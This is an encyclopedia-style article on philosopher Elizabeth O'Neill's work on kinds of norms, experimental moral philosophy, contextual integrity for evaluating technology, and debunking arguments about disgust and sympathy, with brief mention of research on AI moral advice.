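# Elizabeth O'Neill on norms, moral error and AI help with moral judgment

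## Who O'Neill is and what empirical moral philosophy tries to do

Elizabeth O'Neill is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. O'Neill writes about norms, why people hold their moral beliefs, and artificial intelligence that gives moral advice. Norms are the rules and standards, written or not, about what people should, may or must not do. O'Neill's early work draws on psychology and biology. Much of the later work is about technology, including the question of when a person should trust a machine's moral judgment.

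According to Eindhoven University of Technology, O'Neill studied history and biology at Brown University and completed a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh in May 2015. In the dissertation, *The Epistemological Implications of the Causes of Moral Beliefs* (2015), O'Neill asked what the causes of a moral belief reveal about whether it tracks the truth. Edouard Machery, a philosopher who runs experiments on philosophical questions, chaired the committee. O'Neill had moved to Eindhoven by the end of 2015 and spent 2018–2019 as a research fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative.

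O'Neill turned to AI at about the same time. In February 2019 O'Neill began *The Artificial Ethicists*, a nearly four-year project at Eindhoven University of Technology on when people should defer to an AI's moral expertise. 4TU.Ethics, a centre shared by the Dutch technical universities, now lists ethical AI and privacy as O'Neill's main interests in applied ethics, along with interests in moral epistemology, moral psychology and the philosophy of biology.

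### Moral psychology, metaethics and experimental philosophy

Moral psychology, as the term is used here, is the scientific study of how people form moral judgments and act on them. When someone breaks a promise to a dying friend, a moral psychologist asks how many people condemn it, what they feel when they do, and what would change their minds. An ethicist asks whether breaking the promise was wrong. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know.

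Experimental philosophy cuts across all of these. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, define it as the use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. Machery (2024), in *Experimental Philosophy*, also gives a narrower definition, the empirical study of concepts that matter to philosophy, such as knowledge or causation, and of the judgments people make with them. He traces the first attempts to Arne Naess, who studied the concept of truth empirically in 1938, and Richard Brandt, who did anthropological research among the Hopi in the 1950s. Brandt wanted to know whether people who disagree about tormenting animals, for example, disagree about morality or only about whether animals feel pain. The field became a self-aware movement in the early 2000s, and philosophers argued over it for about ten years before mostly getting used to it.

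Whether a psychological finding can count against a moral belief depends partly on what a moral belief is. Cognitivists hold that "breaking that promise was wrong" can be true or false, just as "that bridge is unsafe" can. Non-cognitivists deny this and hold that moral sentences work more like cheers or commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) illustrates the idea with "Boo Knicks" and "Go Celtics", which no one would call true. One difficulty for non-cognitivists is the sentence "eating meat is not morally wrong". A person can mean it sincerely without having any feeling about eating meat, so it is hard to say which cheer or command it expresses.

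Error theorists agree with cognitivists that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, but they think there are no such facts, so every positive moral claim is false. (In Richard Joyce's version, such claims are neither true nor false.) An error theorist can still say that eating meat is not wrong, as long as they are only rejecting the claim that it is wrong and not making the moral claim that people ought to allow it.

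Pyrrhonian sceptics neither assert nor deny that anyone has moral knowledge. People often confuse this position with error theory, but an error theorist has reached a conclusion and has to defend it. In "A Normativity Wager for Skeptics" (2023), O'Neill examines recent arguments that believing some things really do matter is the better bet. O'Neill concludes that these arguments would not directly talk a Pyrrhonian out of their doubts, but that a different bet would change what the Pyrrhonian was motivated to try to do.

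O'Neill's work on moral error starts from modest assumptions. In *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?* (2015), O'Neill assumes cognitivism but does not assume that any moral claim is true. The paper's premises about morality have the form "if there are any moral facts, they have certain general features." Error theorists can accept premises of this form, as can realists, who think moral facts hold whatever anyone believes, and social constructivists, who think societies in some way make them.

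### Can facts about minds bear on what is right?

Many philosophers have doubted that surveys and experiments can contribute anything to moral philosophy. Papineau (2011), in *What is x-phi good for?*, draws a comparison with physics. Cultures differ about the origin of the universe, but this doesn't much interest physicists, because they study the universe and not opinions about it. Philosophers who study moral value are likewise interested first in moral value. Morality is also supposed to guide conduct as well as describe it, which is a further reason for caution. Lying to landlords could be wrong even if nine people in ten approved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* records a standard reply to experiments that find people less virtuous than some theory demands, which is that the results show people falling short and don't count against the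 theory.

The experimenters' best answer is to accept all of this and try to show that people formed certain moral beliefs in an unreliable way. That is a claim about the believers, so it doesn't require inferring what is right from what people think.

Suppose a school head has two files to read. In one, a pupil copied a paragraph from a website into an essay. In the other, a pupil paid a stranger to write the whole essay. The copied paragraph seems to need only a quiet talk if the head reads about the paid essay first, but a formal warning if the head reads the files in the other order. The pupil did the same thing either way, so if there is one right response, the head gets it wrong in at least one of the two orders. We can tell that something is wrong with the head's way of judging without knowing which response is mistaken. Comparing the copied paragraph with the worse case might give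 the head a useful sense of scale, but if the head reconsidered after reading both files, the order would no longer make a difference.

The order effect proves that some of the heads' verdicts are mistaken, and it gives each head a reason to be less sure, but the heads could still be right most of the time. Suppose 100 heads read the files in each order, and 90 choose a warning when the copied paragraph comes first and 70 when it comes second. If a warning is right, 10 heads in the first group and 30 in the second were wrong, so 80 per cent of all the verdicts were correct. If a talk is right, only 20 per cent were. The order effect alone doesn't show which response is right.

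The argument also rests on a premise that did not come from an experiment, namely that the order in which someone considers moral claims does not affect whether they are true. O'Neill gives this as an example of a plausible general feature of moral facts, and adds that the time of day doesn't matter either. The critics are therefore right that psychology alone yields no moral conclusion, but their objection is weaker when almost everybody already accepts the missing premise.

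Other arguments of this kind need stronger moral assumptions. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most subjects approved of pulling a switch to send it towards one person instead. Fewer approved of pushing someone off a bridge to stop it, and Greene attributed their reluctance to an emotional response to the thought of causing physical harm. He and the philosopher Peter Singer then used the findings to discount that reluctance. But their argument works only if killing someone at close quarters is morally no different from killing them at a distance, which people dispute. O'Neill counts that assumption as a significant moral commitment and tries to avoid relying on any like it. This seems the right way to separate such arguments from less demanding ones, because the evidence may be equally good in both,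 but they differ in how much the experimenter has to assume about morality.

Defenders of traditional methods also reply that trained philosophers do not make the mistakes that survey subjects make. Machery thinks the evidence suggests otherwise, and cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which philosophers' biases persisted despite training and reflection. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reply instead that philosophy never relied on intuitive verdicts about cases, so it loses nothing if they are unreliable. Even if they are right about academic philosophy, this does not help the school head, who has to decide what to do about the pupil and has little besides such verdicts to go on.

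### *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy*

O'Neill was still a graduate student when Machery and O'Neill (2014) brought these disputes together in *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy*. Eight chapters, in four opposed pairs, follow their joint introduction, "Experimental Philosophy: What Is It Good For?" None of the pairs is about ethics proper, though the one on free will and responsibility comes closest. The book is therefore evidence of how O'Neill came to approach philosophy, but it contains little about O'Neill's views on morality.

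The first pair concerns proper names. Machery and others had found cultural differences in people's intuitions about whom a name refers to, and Machery argues that these differences matter for Saul Kripke's famous theory of names. Genoveva Martí answers with a more exact version of Papineau's complaint. She says that Kripke relied on how people use names, and that a survey of intuitions shows at best how people *think* they use them.

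In the chapters on consciousness, Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argue that people have a fast mental process that attributes minds to anything with a face or a certain way of moving, and a slow one that can override it. Justin Sytsma adjusted their experiment, ran four follow-up studies, and got a different pattern of answers. O'Neill pointed readers to the Fiala chapter the next year, when discussing why people attribute pain to robots. On free will, Joshua Knobe contends that ordinary people see human action as outside the chain of causes, while Eddy Nahmias and Morgan Thompson think the ordinary view isn't detailed enough to commit anyone to that.

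The last pair matters most for O'Neill's later arguments because it is about reliability. Kenneth Boyd and Jennifer Nagel defend epistemic intuitions, which are people's verdicts on whether a character in a story knows something or merely believes it. They think these intuitions are fallible but good enough to keep using as evidence. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reply that "reliable" can mean either that a fixed, fairly large share of the verdicts are true, or that enough are true for the purpose at hand, in which case the required share rises with the stakes. In the school example, being right four times in five may be enough for deciding whom to have a talk with, but it would be a poor basis for expelling anyone.

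Cath (2015), reviewing the book in *Review of Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy*, was not persuaded that this distinction mattered much. Cath argued that if people's verdicts are generally accurate, that is still some reason to trust a particular verdict until someone shows what is wrong with it. Alexander and Weinberg had also warned against drawing broad conclusions from single studies. Cath thought the warning applied equally to them, since the results so far were too conflicting and preliminary to support sweeping reforms of philosophical method. That was a fair judgment in 2015. Machery has since reported that the field's findings replicate fairly well, which addresses part of the worry but does not settle how much philosophy ought to change because of them.

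As editors, O'Neill and Machery gave critics of the experimental approach as much room as its supporters. O'Neill's own early papers show some of the same balance. They use experiments freely, and they examine at length which extra assumptions are needed before an experiment can count against a belief.

### Main works and the questions that connect them

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, and Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, list O'Neill's publications. O'Neill co-wrote much of this work, including the main piece on AI advice, *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*. In it, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) consider people who want an AI system to help them live up to their own values.

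| Year | Work | Written or edited by |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy* | Joint: Machery and O'Neill (editors) |
| 2015 | *The Epistemological Implications of the Causes of Moral Beliefs* (dissertation) | O'Neill |
| 2015 | "Relativizing Innateness", on what it means to call a trait innate | O'Neill |
| 2015 | "Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?" | O'Neill |
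| 2017 | "Kinds of Norms" | O'Neill |
| 2019 | "The Normative Sense", on how far thinking about norms varies between cultures | Joint: O'Neill and Machery |
| 2022 | "Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change" | O'Neill |
| 2022 | "Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants" | Joint: O'Neill and colleagues |
| 2023 | "A Normativity Wager for Skeptics" | O'Neill |
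| 2023 | "Digital Wormholes", on cameras, microphones and other sensors | O'Neill |
| 2025 | "Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs", on technology and moral revolutions | Joint: Hopster, Arora, Blunden, Eriksen, Frank, Hermann, Klenk, O'Neill and Steinert |

Three questions connect the parts of this list about moral judgment. How should we sort norms into kinds, and is there a natural line between moral rules and conventions? When do the causes of a moral belief count against it? And should people use AI to improve their moral judgment, given that they may end up accepting what it says about things they do not understand?

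O'Neill sees at least some of these as continuous. In *Evaluating whether AI systems are ethical*, an Eindhoven University of Technology interview, they asked what an AI system would have to be like before its advice to become a vegetarian was worth considering. They said this raises older philosophical problems, including how to evaluate the processes that generate moral judgments. O'Neill had asked a similar question about human beings in their dissertation.

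## How many kinds of norms there are

By the age of four, most children treat a rule against hitting differently from a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing this in the 1970s, and his results are still the best evidence that norms come in two basic kinds, moral and conventional. O'Neill thinks that people in some cultures probably don't divide norms this way, and that we need more than one way of sorting norms because we sort them for different reasons.

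### Turiel's test

Turiel disagreed with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children under about six call an act wrong only because people get punished for it. If Kohlberg was right, young children should treat all rules alike. To test this, an experimenter tells a child a short story about, say, someone pushing a classmate off a swing, and asks whether the act was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it or the head teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Some versions also ask how serious the act is. Finally, the child explains why it is wrong.

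If the child says the act is wrong whatever the authorities say and wherever it happens, Turiel concludes that the child sees it as a moral violation. He expected children to justify these judgments by mentioning harm, injustice or someone's rights. If the child says that permission would make the act all right and that other schools could have different rules, he concludes that the child sees it as a conventional violation. For these, he expected children to mention custom, good order or the risk of punishment.

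Children mostly answered as Turiel predicted, which showed that Kohlberg was wrong about young children. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris retells Turiel's conversation with a five-year-old boy who said that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it hurts people. But the boy saw no problem with a child going naked on warm days if the school's rules allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, researchers have found the same pattern in adults, in people of several nationalities and religions, and in children with autism.

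It is less obvious that the first pattern of answers picks out *moral* judgments. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who had argued for decades about the definition of morality without agreeing. The philosopher Victor Kumar defends the criteria by comparing moral judgment to natural kinds such as gold. Scientists started with obvious samples of gold, found what they had in common, and used that to decide doubtful cases. Psychologists can likewise start with obvious moral judgments. If the people who make them nearly always regard the rule as general and independent of authority, and if some psychological law ties these features together, then moral judgment is a real psychological category and not just a convenient label.

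Kumar allows for exceptions. In one study, Orthodox Jewish children thought that certain religious rules held whatever the authorities said, but not that they applied to everyone. A few such cases needn't count against a natural kind, just as a three-legged dog doesn't count against dogs being one.

Some philosophers have drawn large conclusions from the test. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of it to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, and the psychopathic group responded to moral and conventional violations in the same way. Neil Levy inferred that psychopaths don't understand what makes a moral norm moral and should not be held morally responsible for what they do. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified version to 109 offenders, psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

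### Harmless offences and harmful customs

Turiel also claimed that the acts people treat as moral violations are those that involve harm, injustice or rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues tested this with orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and with Christians and Jews in Chicago. The Indian participants thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, or for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. They regarded these as moral violations, judging by their answers to Shweder's questions. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

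Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indian participants did see harm. These participants believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed fish was a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. If this is right, the two groups agreed that causing harm is wrong but disagreed about what causes it. Brandt had wondered the same thing about people who disagree over tormenting animals.

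Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, therefore asked people about harm directly. They told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about acts that were meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it, or someone cleaning a toilet with the national flag. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether the custom would be wrong in a foreign country where it was very common. Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, took a moralizing stance, and their feelings about an act predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt has since stressed that social class mattered much more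 than country.

Turiel's defenders object to the questions Haidt's team asked. People punish breaches of convention too, so asking about punishment can't separate moral rules from conventions, and the team never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable. Defenders also think people see harm where experimenters see none. Shaun Nichols had found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own glass of water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it, and he attributed this to disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked about harm, 71 per cent said the spitting negatively affected the other guests. Royzman and colleagues (2011) add that harm, broadly understood, was the best predictor of whether people moralized the spitting and a case of sibling incest.

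Royzman and colleagues also suggested that Haidt's poorer participants may have had trouble imagining a different set of customs. They found that people who tend to go with their first answer on a reasoning test were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. But they did not compare social classes themselves, so their suggestion remains a guess.

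Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues avoid the main faults in Haidt's method. They used similar stories and asked about harm, but kept close to Turiel's own questions about authority and place. Participants still treated many acts as moral violations after saying that the acts harmed no one. Turiel had found something similar in 1991, when many American students said that incest was wrong in every country and regardless of the law, but explained this by appealing to custom or to what is normal. Turiel and his co-authors decided to keep the word "moral" for the standard cases of harm, unfairness and violated rights. They were entitled to do so, but their definition is then partly a choice of terms and not purely a discovery about how people think.

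Harmful acts raise the opposite problem. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things that primary-school children might do to each other. In an internet study with a much wider range of harms, they did not find the usual pattern of answers. Daniel Fessler and colleagues later found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. The stories in these two studies included whipping, slavery and wife beating. Someone might condemn a whipping today but accept one from three centuries ago, or one that an officer had permission to give. That person sees the harm but treats the rule against whipping much as a child treats a conventional rule, such as the one about pyjamas.

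Paulo Sousa and colleagues criticized the 2007 study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. One possible worry is that people who seem to accept a whipping from long ago are really excusing the sailors of the time, who knew no better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether moral judgment is a natural kind is an open question. The evidence now looks like a bigger problem for Kumar than a few stray exceptions, because exceptions appear as soon as researchers test violations beyond those of the schoolyard. Even with schoolyard violations, an unpublished study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that children no longer distinguished moral from conventional violations when the two were chosen to seem equally serious to them.

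### O'Neill's pluralism about norms

If morality covers more than harm, justice and rights, we need an account of what else it covers. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed, sorts moral concerns by subject into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Turiel's definition mainly covers the first two, and his test classifies rules by how people think they apply rather than by subject. Haidt's questionnaires measure how strongly a person endorses each foundation, and he thinks political groups within a country differ in their moral intuitions much as cultures do.

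O'Neill surveyed both approaches, among others, in *Kinds of norms* (2017) and concluded that it is useful to classify norms in several ways, because different features of norms matter for different goals. Westra and Andrews report in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that Daniel Kelly calls the number of classifications "an embarrassment of riches".

The rule that a widow should not eat fish counts as moral by the answers that Shweder's participants gave. In moral foundations theory it probably belongs under purity, though it also involves loyalty to the dead husband, and harm if his spirit will suffer. If we sort rules by whom they bind, it belongs with the rule that judges wear robes, since both apply only to people in a certain position. We could also sort rules by how a person came to hold them. Kelly separates norms that people internalize automatically from norms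 that they avow, or deliberately adopt. A widow who grew up with the fish rule could have internalized it, while one who married into a community that follows it could have avowed it.

A psychologist studying how children learn rules might start with Turiel's questions. A doctor worried about how little protein widows eat would do better to ask what people think fish does to a widow, who would object if she ate it, and whether she would feel guilty. Knowing whether the rule against widows eating fish is moral or conventional would hardly help the doctor.

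Pluralism doesn't make all classifications equally good. If the features in Turiel's test don't go together, his categories will mislead anyone who uses them to predict what people think about whipping. Pluralism is also compatible with Kumar's view that moral judgment is a natural kind, since the doctor would still need other categories. Sackris goes further than O'Neill and wants philosophers to stop treating the moral–conventional distinction as important. He argues that if no distinctive mental process produces moral judgments, we learn nothing deep about how people judge by sorting norms into moral and conventional. A pluralist can agree and still use the distinction where it helps, for example in describing what four-year-olds understand.

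O'Neill had treated the concept of innateness in a similar way two years earlier. Some philosophers of biology wanted to abandon the concept, and André Ariew identified it with canalization, the tendency of a trait to develop in the same way despite differences in the environment. In "Relativizing Innateness", which PhilPeople summarizes, O'Neill argues that the concept is useful in many kinds of research, and that calling a trait innate means that specified changes in the environment don't affect whether it appears. Suppose a bird will sing its species' song even if it never hears another bird, but won't if its diet is poor. The song is innate with respect to hearing other birds but not with respect to diet, and there is no further question about whether it is really innate.

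The two papers treat different things as relative. In the paper on innateness, whether the song is innate depends on which changes in the environment the biologist is asking about, and once those are specified, the answer is a matter of fact. In the paper on norms, a person's goals determine which facts about norms are worth using to sort them, but not what those facts are.

### What people everywhere may share

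In *The normative sense*, O'Neill and Machery conclude that the moral–conventional distinction is probably not universal, and that several other concepts and principles proposed as universal may be local too. They think people everywhere may still make norms about a preferred set of subjects and externalize norms, which means experiencing them as holding independently of what oneself or one's group happens to want. Someone who externalizes the rule against stealing feels that stealing would be wrong even if they and all their neighbours came to like the idea.

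Externalization could be universal even if the moral–conventional distinction is not. Shweder's Indian participants treated hardly any of the rules in his study as mere conventions. People who externalize nearly all their norms have little use for a category of rules that anyone in charge could change. But Shweder did not ask quite the same questions as Turiel, and other studies have found Turiel's pattern in several countries, so O'Neill and Machery seem about right to say "probably".

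Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues against the view that the psychology of norms in general is inherited genetically. She lists O'Neill and Machery among those who write about mental mechanisms that genetic evolution has specialized for handling norms. Defenders of inherited mechanisms point out that all cultures have norms, and that children adopt them early and without much teaching. For example, three-year-olds will protest "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet does something differently from an adult.

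Heyes thinks people inherit general learning abilities, which many other animals share, but that children develop the ability to understand and discuss rules through their dealings with other people. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that people pass on through culture, much as they pass on the rules themselves. If she is right, parents, teachers and politicians play a larger part in maintaining norms than they would if people inherited this ability. Heyes offers this as a theory for researchers to test against the inherited view, and does not claim to have proved it.

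O'Neill's account of innateness helps to show what evidence would be relevant. Children in all known societies grow up among people who correct them and talk about rules. The universality of norms therefore doesn't show whether children would develop the same abilities without that correction and talk, which is one of the main disagreements between Heyes and her opponents. O'Neill and Machery's two candidates could hold either way. People everywhere might externalize norms because of their genes, or because adults everywhere tell children that stealing is wrong, usually without limiting the claim to their own society.

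Westra and Andrews credit O'Neill with pluralism about how to classify norms. They also think that different mental processes sustain different norms, and that these processes vary from person to person. One person in a queue may be following a rule they could state, while another copies the people in front and a third fears being shouted at. Their claim is about psychology and could turn out to be false, whereas O'Neill's recommendation could be good advice even if a single mental system handled every norm.

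Westra and Andrews also describe a case where researchers disagree about what counts as a norm. Chimpanzees sometimes step in to prevent infanticide. Some researchers say that this can't show a norm unless the chimpanzees represent a rule, while others care more about what the chimpanzees feel, so no experiment would satisfy both. O'Neill's pluralism allows for both definitions, but each camp would have to say which one it is using and why.

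### Contextual integrity and new technology

In 2022 O'Neill asked how to judge a new technology that upsets existing norms. To answer this, they looked at which part of life a norm belongs to and what it does for the people there. The idea came from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, she wanted to explain what is troubling about surveillance in public places, where people have not hidden anything. She holds that privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit its context. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* gives the example of a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's health. The patient was right to tell the doctor, but the doctor broke the norms for medical information by passing it on.

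O'Neill's *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022) extends contextual integrity from privacy to everything people value. A context, such as a school or a hospital, has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the ends its people share. Someone assessing a technology asks which norms it would disturb and how it would affect individual and shared ends. Finally, they decide whether they accept those shared ends, and may bring in ethical principles from outside the context.

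O'Neill later used the example of artificial wombs. These might disturb the norm that women have a special role in raising children, and weaken a bond that can form during pregnancy. But the evaluator might find that the norm hinders equality, that parents and children can bond in other ways, and that the health gains are very large. The technology would then increase the integrity of the context while overturning one of the oldest practices.

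Until the evaluator has worked this out, O'Neill recommends caution about removing a long-standing norm if we don't know why it exists, since it may be useful. van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, replies that a norm can also last because it suits the powerful, and that in other cases, such as climate change, the greater danger is changing norms too slowly. He adds that some harmful technologies disturb no established norm. For example, many societies had no norms about damage to the climate when coal plants arrived. Social media cause a different problem by mixing friendship, work and public debate, so people don't know which norms to apply.

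In the 2023 reply, O'Neill accepts that some bad technologies don't violate contextual integrity. In a society that valued industry and cared nothing for nature, the evaluator would find no fault with a coal plant in the first steps, but could still object in the last step by arguing that nature has value in itself. O'Neill also says that caution should be greater for older norms and for norms whose purpose we don't understand, and smaller where circumstances have changed a lot. With social media, the evaluator can treat a whole society as one context and ask whether mixing smaller contexts undermines what the society's members want.

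The answer about caution is convincing because it specifies when people should stop deferring to tradition. The answer about coal is weaker because its correct verdict comes entirely from the evaluator's existing concern for nature, not from contextual integrity.

Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, raises a related problem for Nissenbaum's original version. Nissenbaum judged the tracking of web searches by the norms of libraries, which keep readers' enquiries confidential. Prégent objects that those norms get their authority from the history and purposes of libraries, so they have no obvious authority over the web. This objection applies less to O'Neill's version, because someone who finds no settled norms can still ask how a technology affects people's ends.

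But van de Poel doubts that ends are an adequate basis for judging a technology. O'Neill uses the word for all of a person's evaluative attitudes, and van de Poel points out that some of those attitudes may be mistaken. He suggests looking instead at whether a technology supports important human capabilities. O'Neill holds that people can only judge by ends they have, and that this is part of reasoning about what to do. Even so, an evaluator who shared the industrial society's indifference to nature could carefully follow every step and approve the coal plant.

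## When the causes of a moral belief count against it

The evaluator who approves the coal plant may be indifferent to nature only because everyone around them was. If they found this out, they might trust their verdict less. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of what caused it. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* argues that the proper response is to withhold judgment, not to conclude that the belief is false. For example, an interviewer who realises they rejected a candidate out of prejudice hasn't learned that the candidate was good.

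### Street and Joyce on evolution

The best-known arguments of this kind are about evolution. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Ancestors who felt that they should protect their children left more descendants than any who didn't. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children.

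Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the moral facts they believe in. If they say it isn't, then our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides push it. It would be an amazing coincidence if our values were mostly right. Careful reflection wouldn't help, because we can only test some of our values against others that have the same origin.

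Realists may say instead that our ancestors did better because they could grasp moral facts. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who value their children feed them, and so have more descendants, whether or not children really are valuable. She concludes that we should give up realism, and that we can keep many of our values if we accept that value depends on our attitudes.

Richard Joyce draws a more sceptical conclusion. He argues that we can explain why people make moral judgments without supposing that any of them are true. If so, people would make these judgments whether or not they were true, and we have no grounds for keeping them. In a later book he argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs, but Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds his reasons unconvincing.

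Both arguments depend on evolutionary history, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether Street's and Joyce's versions of it are plausible. Street herself says her argument is conditional on rough speculations about evolution. Critics also ask what we may assume about morality when we assess how far evolution has distorted our moral beliefs. If we may assume that children's survival is good, evolution seems to have led us to at least one moral truth. But if we may not assume anything about what is good, it is hard to see how we could tell that evolution has led us astray.

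### Why O'Neill starts with proximal causes

O'Neill thinks that arguments from evolution can be useful but are the wrong place to start. A proximal cause of a belief is the psychological process that directly produces it, such as a feeling of disgust, and a distal cause is something that produced that process, such as evolution. In a 2013 conference abstract, *Biological causes and the epistemic status of moral beliefs*, O'Neill had already said that philosophers were neglecting proximal causes, even though psychologists had collected plenty of evidence about them.

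In "Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?", O'Neill argues for this order with an example from mathematics. Juana learned to reason about some mathematical problems from a reputable textbook. Marta learned from a local mystic who usually teaches falsehoods and tricks that don't work. If this is all we know, we should trust Juana's answers more. But Marta happened to learn a reliable method. Once we have examined her method and found it reliable, where she learned it no longer matters. However much we know about the mystic, though, we could still learn something by looking at how Marta reasons.

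O'Neill allows that distal causes matter when the evidence about a proximal process is conflicting or thin. They could also matter if we wanted to know whether future generations will have reliable moral beliefs, since evolution may keep changing the processes that produce such beliefs.

Moral beliefs are harder to check than Marta's answers. We can test her method by comparing its results with a proof, but we have no comparable test for someone's moral judgments. O'Neill doubts that we could confidently conclude, from the features of our moral psychology alone, that it tracks moral facts, but thinks we can sometimes conclude that it doesn't. An inquiry that starts with proximal causes will therefore discredit some beliefs and vindicate few, and it leaves Street's question open for any belief it doesn't discredit.

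### Truth tracking

O'Neill takes the idea of truth tracking from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, who defines it with two conditional probabilities. If p is a claim, a person tracks the truth about p when both of these are high:

- P(the person believes p | p is true)
- P(the person does not believe p | p is false)

Both are necessary. Someone who condemns everything will condemn every wrong act, so the first probability is 1 for any claim that an act is wrong. But the second is 0, because they also condemn every innocent act.

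This definition is hard to apply to basic moral principles. If torturing people for fun is wrong in every possible world, it is unclear what the second probability would be, because there is no situation in which it isn't wrong. The definition is easier to apply to judgments about many different cases, such as whether each of a hundred beings is in pain.

O'Neill has two strategies for showing that a process fails to track moral truth. The first is to find a feature of the process that doesn't fit plausible general features of moral facts, as in the example of the school head's two files. The second is to find a step in the process that we can check without making a moral judgment, and show that people often get that step wrong.

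### Disgust

O'Neill applies the first strategy to disgust, which they describe as "sticky", meaning that it spreads easily from one thing to another and is hard to remove. People refuse juice after someone has stirred it with a new comb or a sterilized cockroach, and they don't want to wear an amputee's clothes. If someone finds a group of people disgusting, the feeling may spread to the group's traditions and symbols, whatever they are, and the person may continue to think of them as wrong.

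Moral facts, if there are any, presumably don't work like this. An innocent custom doesn't become wrong because we find the people who practise it disgusting. O'Neill concludes that disgust is unlikely to track any moral property, and that we should have less confidence in moral beliefs it has substantially influenced.

The philosopher Daniel Kelly had already used the same features of disgust to reach the same conclusion. But O'Neill points out that Kelly and a co-author relied on the assumption that poisons and germs are not morally relevant. O'Neill needs only the weaker assumption that badness doesn't spread as easily as disgust does.

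This is plausible, but wrongness does sometimes spread. Buying a bicycle is normally fine, but not from the person who stole it. In that case we can say why the theft matters to the sale, and the objection disappears if the bicycle turns out not to be stolen. The person who refuses the juice, however, knows that the cockroach was sterile and still won't drink it. O'Neill's argument is therefore stronger when it relies on both parts of stickiness than on spreading alone.

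### Sympathy

O'Neill uses the second strategy for sympathy, by which they mean the emotional process that helps us notice who is in pain. They assume, for the sake of argument, that if sympathy helps us form true moral beliefs, it does so by picking out beings in pain. We can often check whether it has done this without settling any moral question.

Sympathy can fail when people don't recognize others' pain. O'Neill cites *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz 2012), which reported that Americans assume Black people feel less pain than White people. The participants included nurses and nursing students. The researchers also examined injury reports from American professional football, in which people rated injured Black players more likely than injured White players to appear in the next game.

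O'Neill presents this as a case of people empathizing less with outsiders, but Trawalter and colleagues found the bias in Black participants too. They traced it to beliefs about status and hardship rather than to race as such. The result for Black participants is weak. In a 2016 correction, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz reported a final sample of 27, in which the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). It was significant (p = 0.009) when they added 5 people they had excluded for not being native English speakers or born in the United States.

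Other studies confirm that people judge others' pain differently depending on race, though they don't always favour their own. *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* reports that medical students were slower to recognize pain in Black faces than in White ones and rated it as less intense. But *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* reports that Chinese observers gave lower pain ratings to East Asian faces than to others, perhaps because they expected East Asians to show pain less readily.

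These results show that people misjudge pain, which is most of what O'Neill needs, but they don't show that *sympathy* is responsible. A nurse with no failure of sympathy might still falsely believe that people with hard lives get used to pain.

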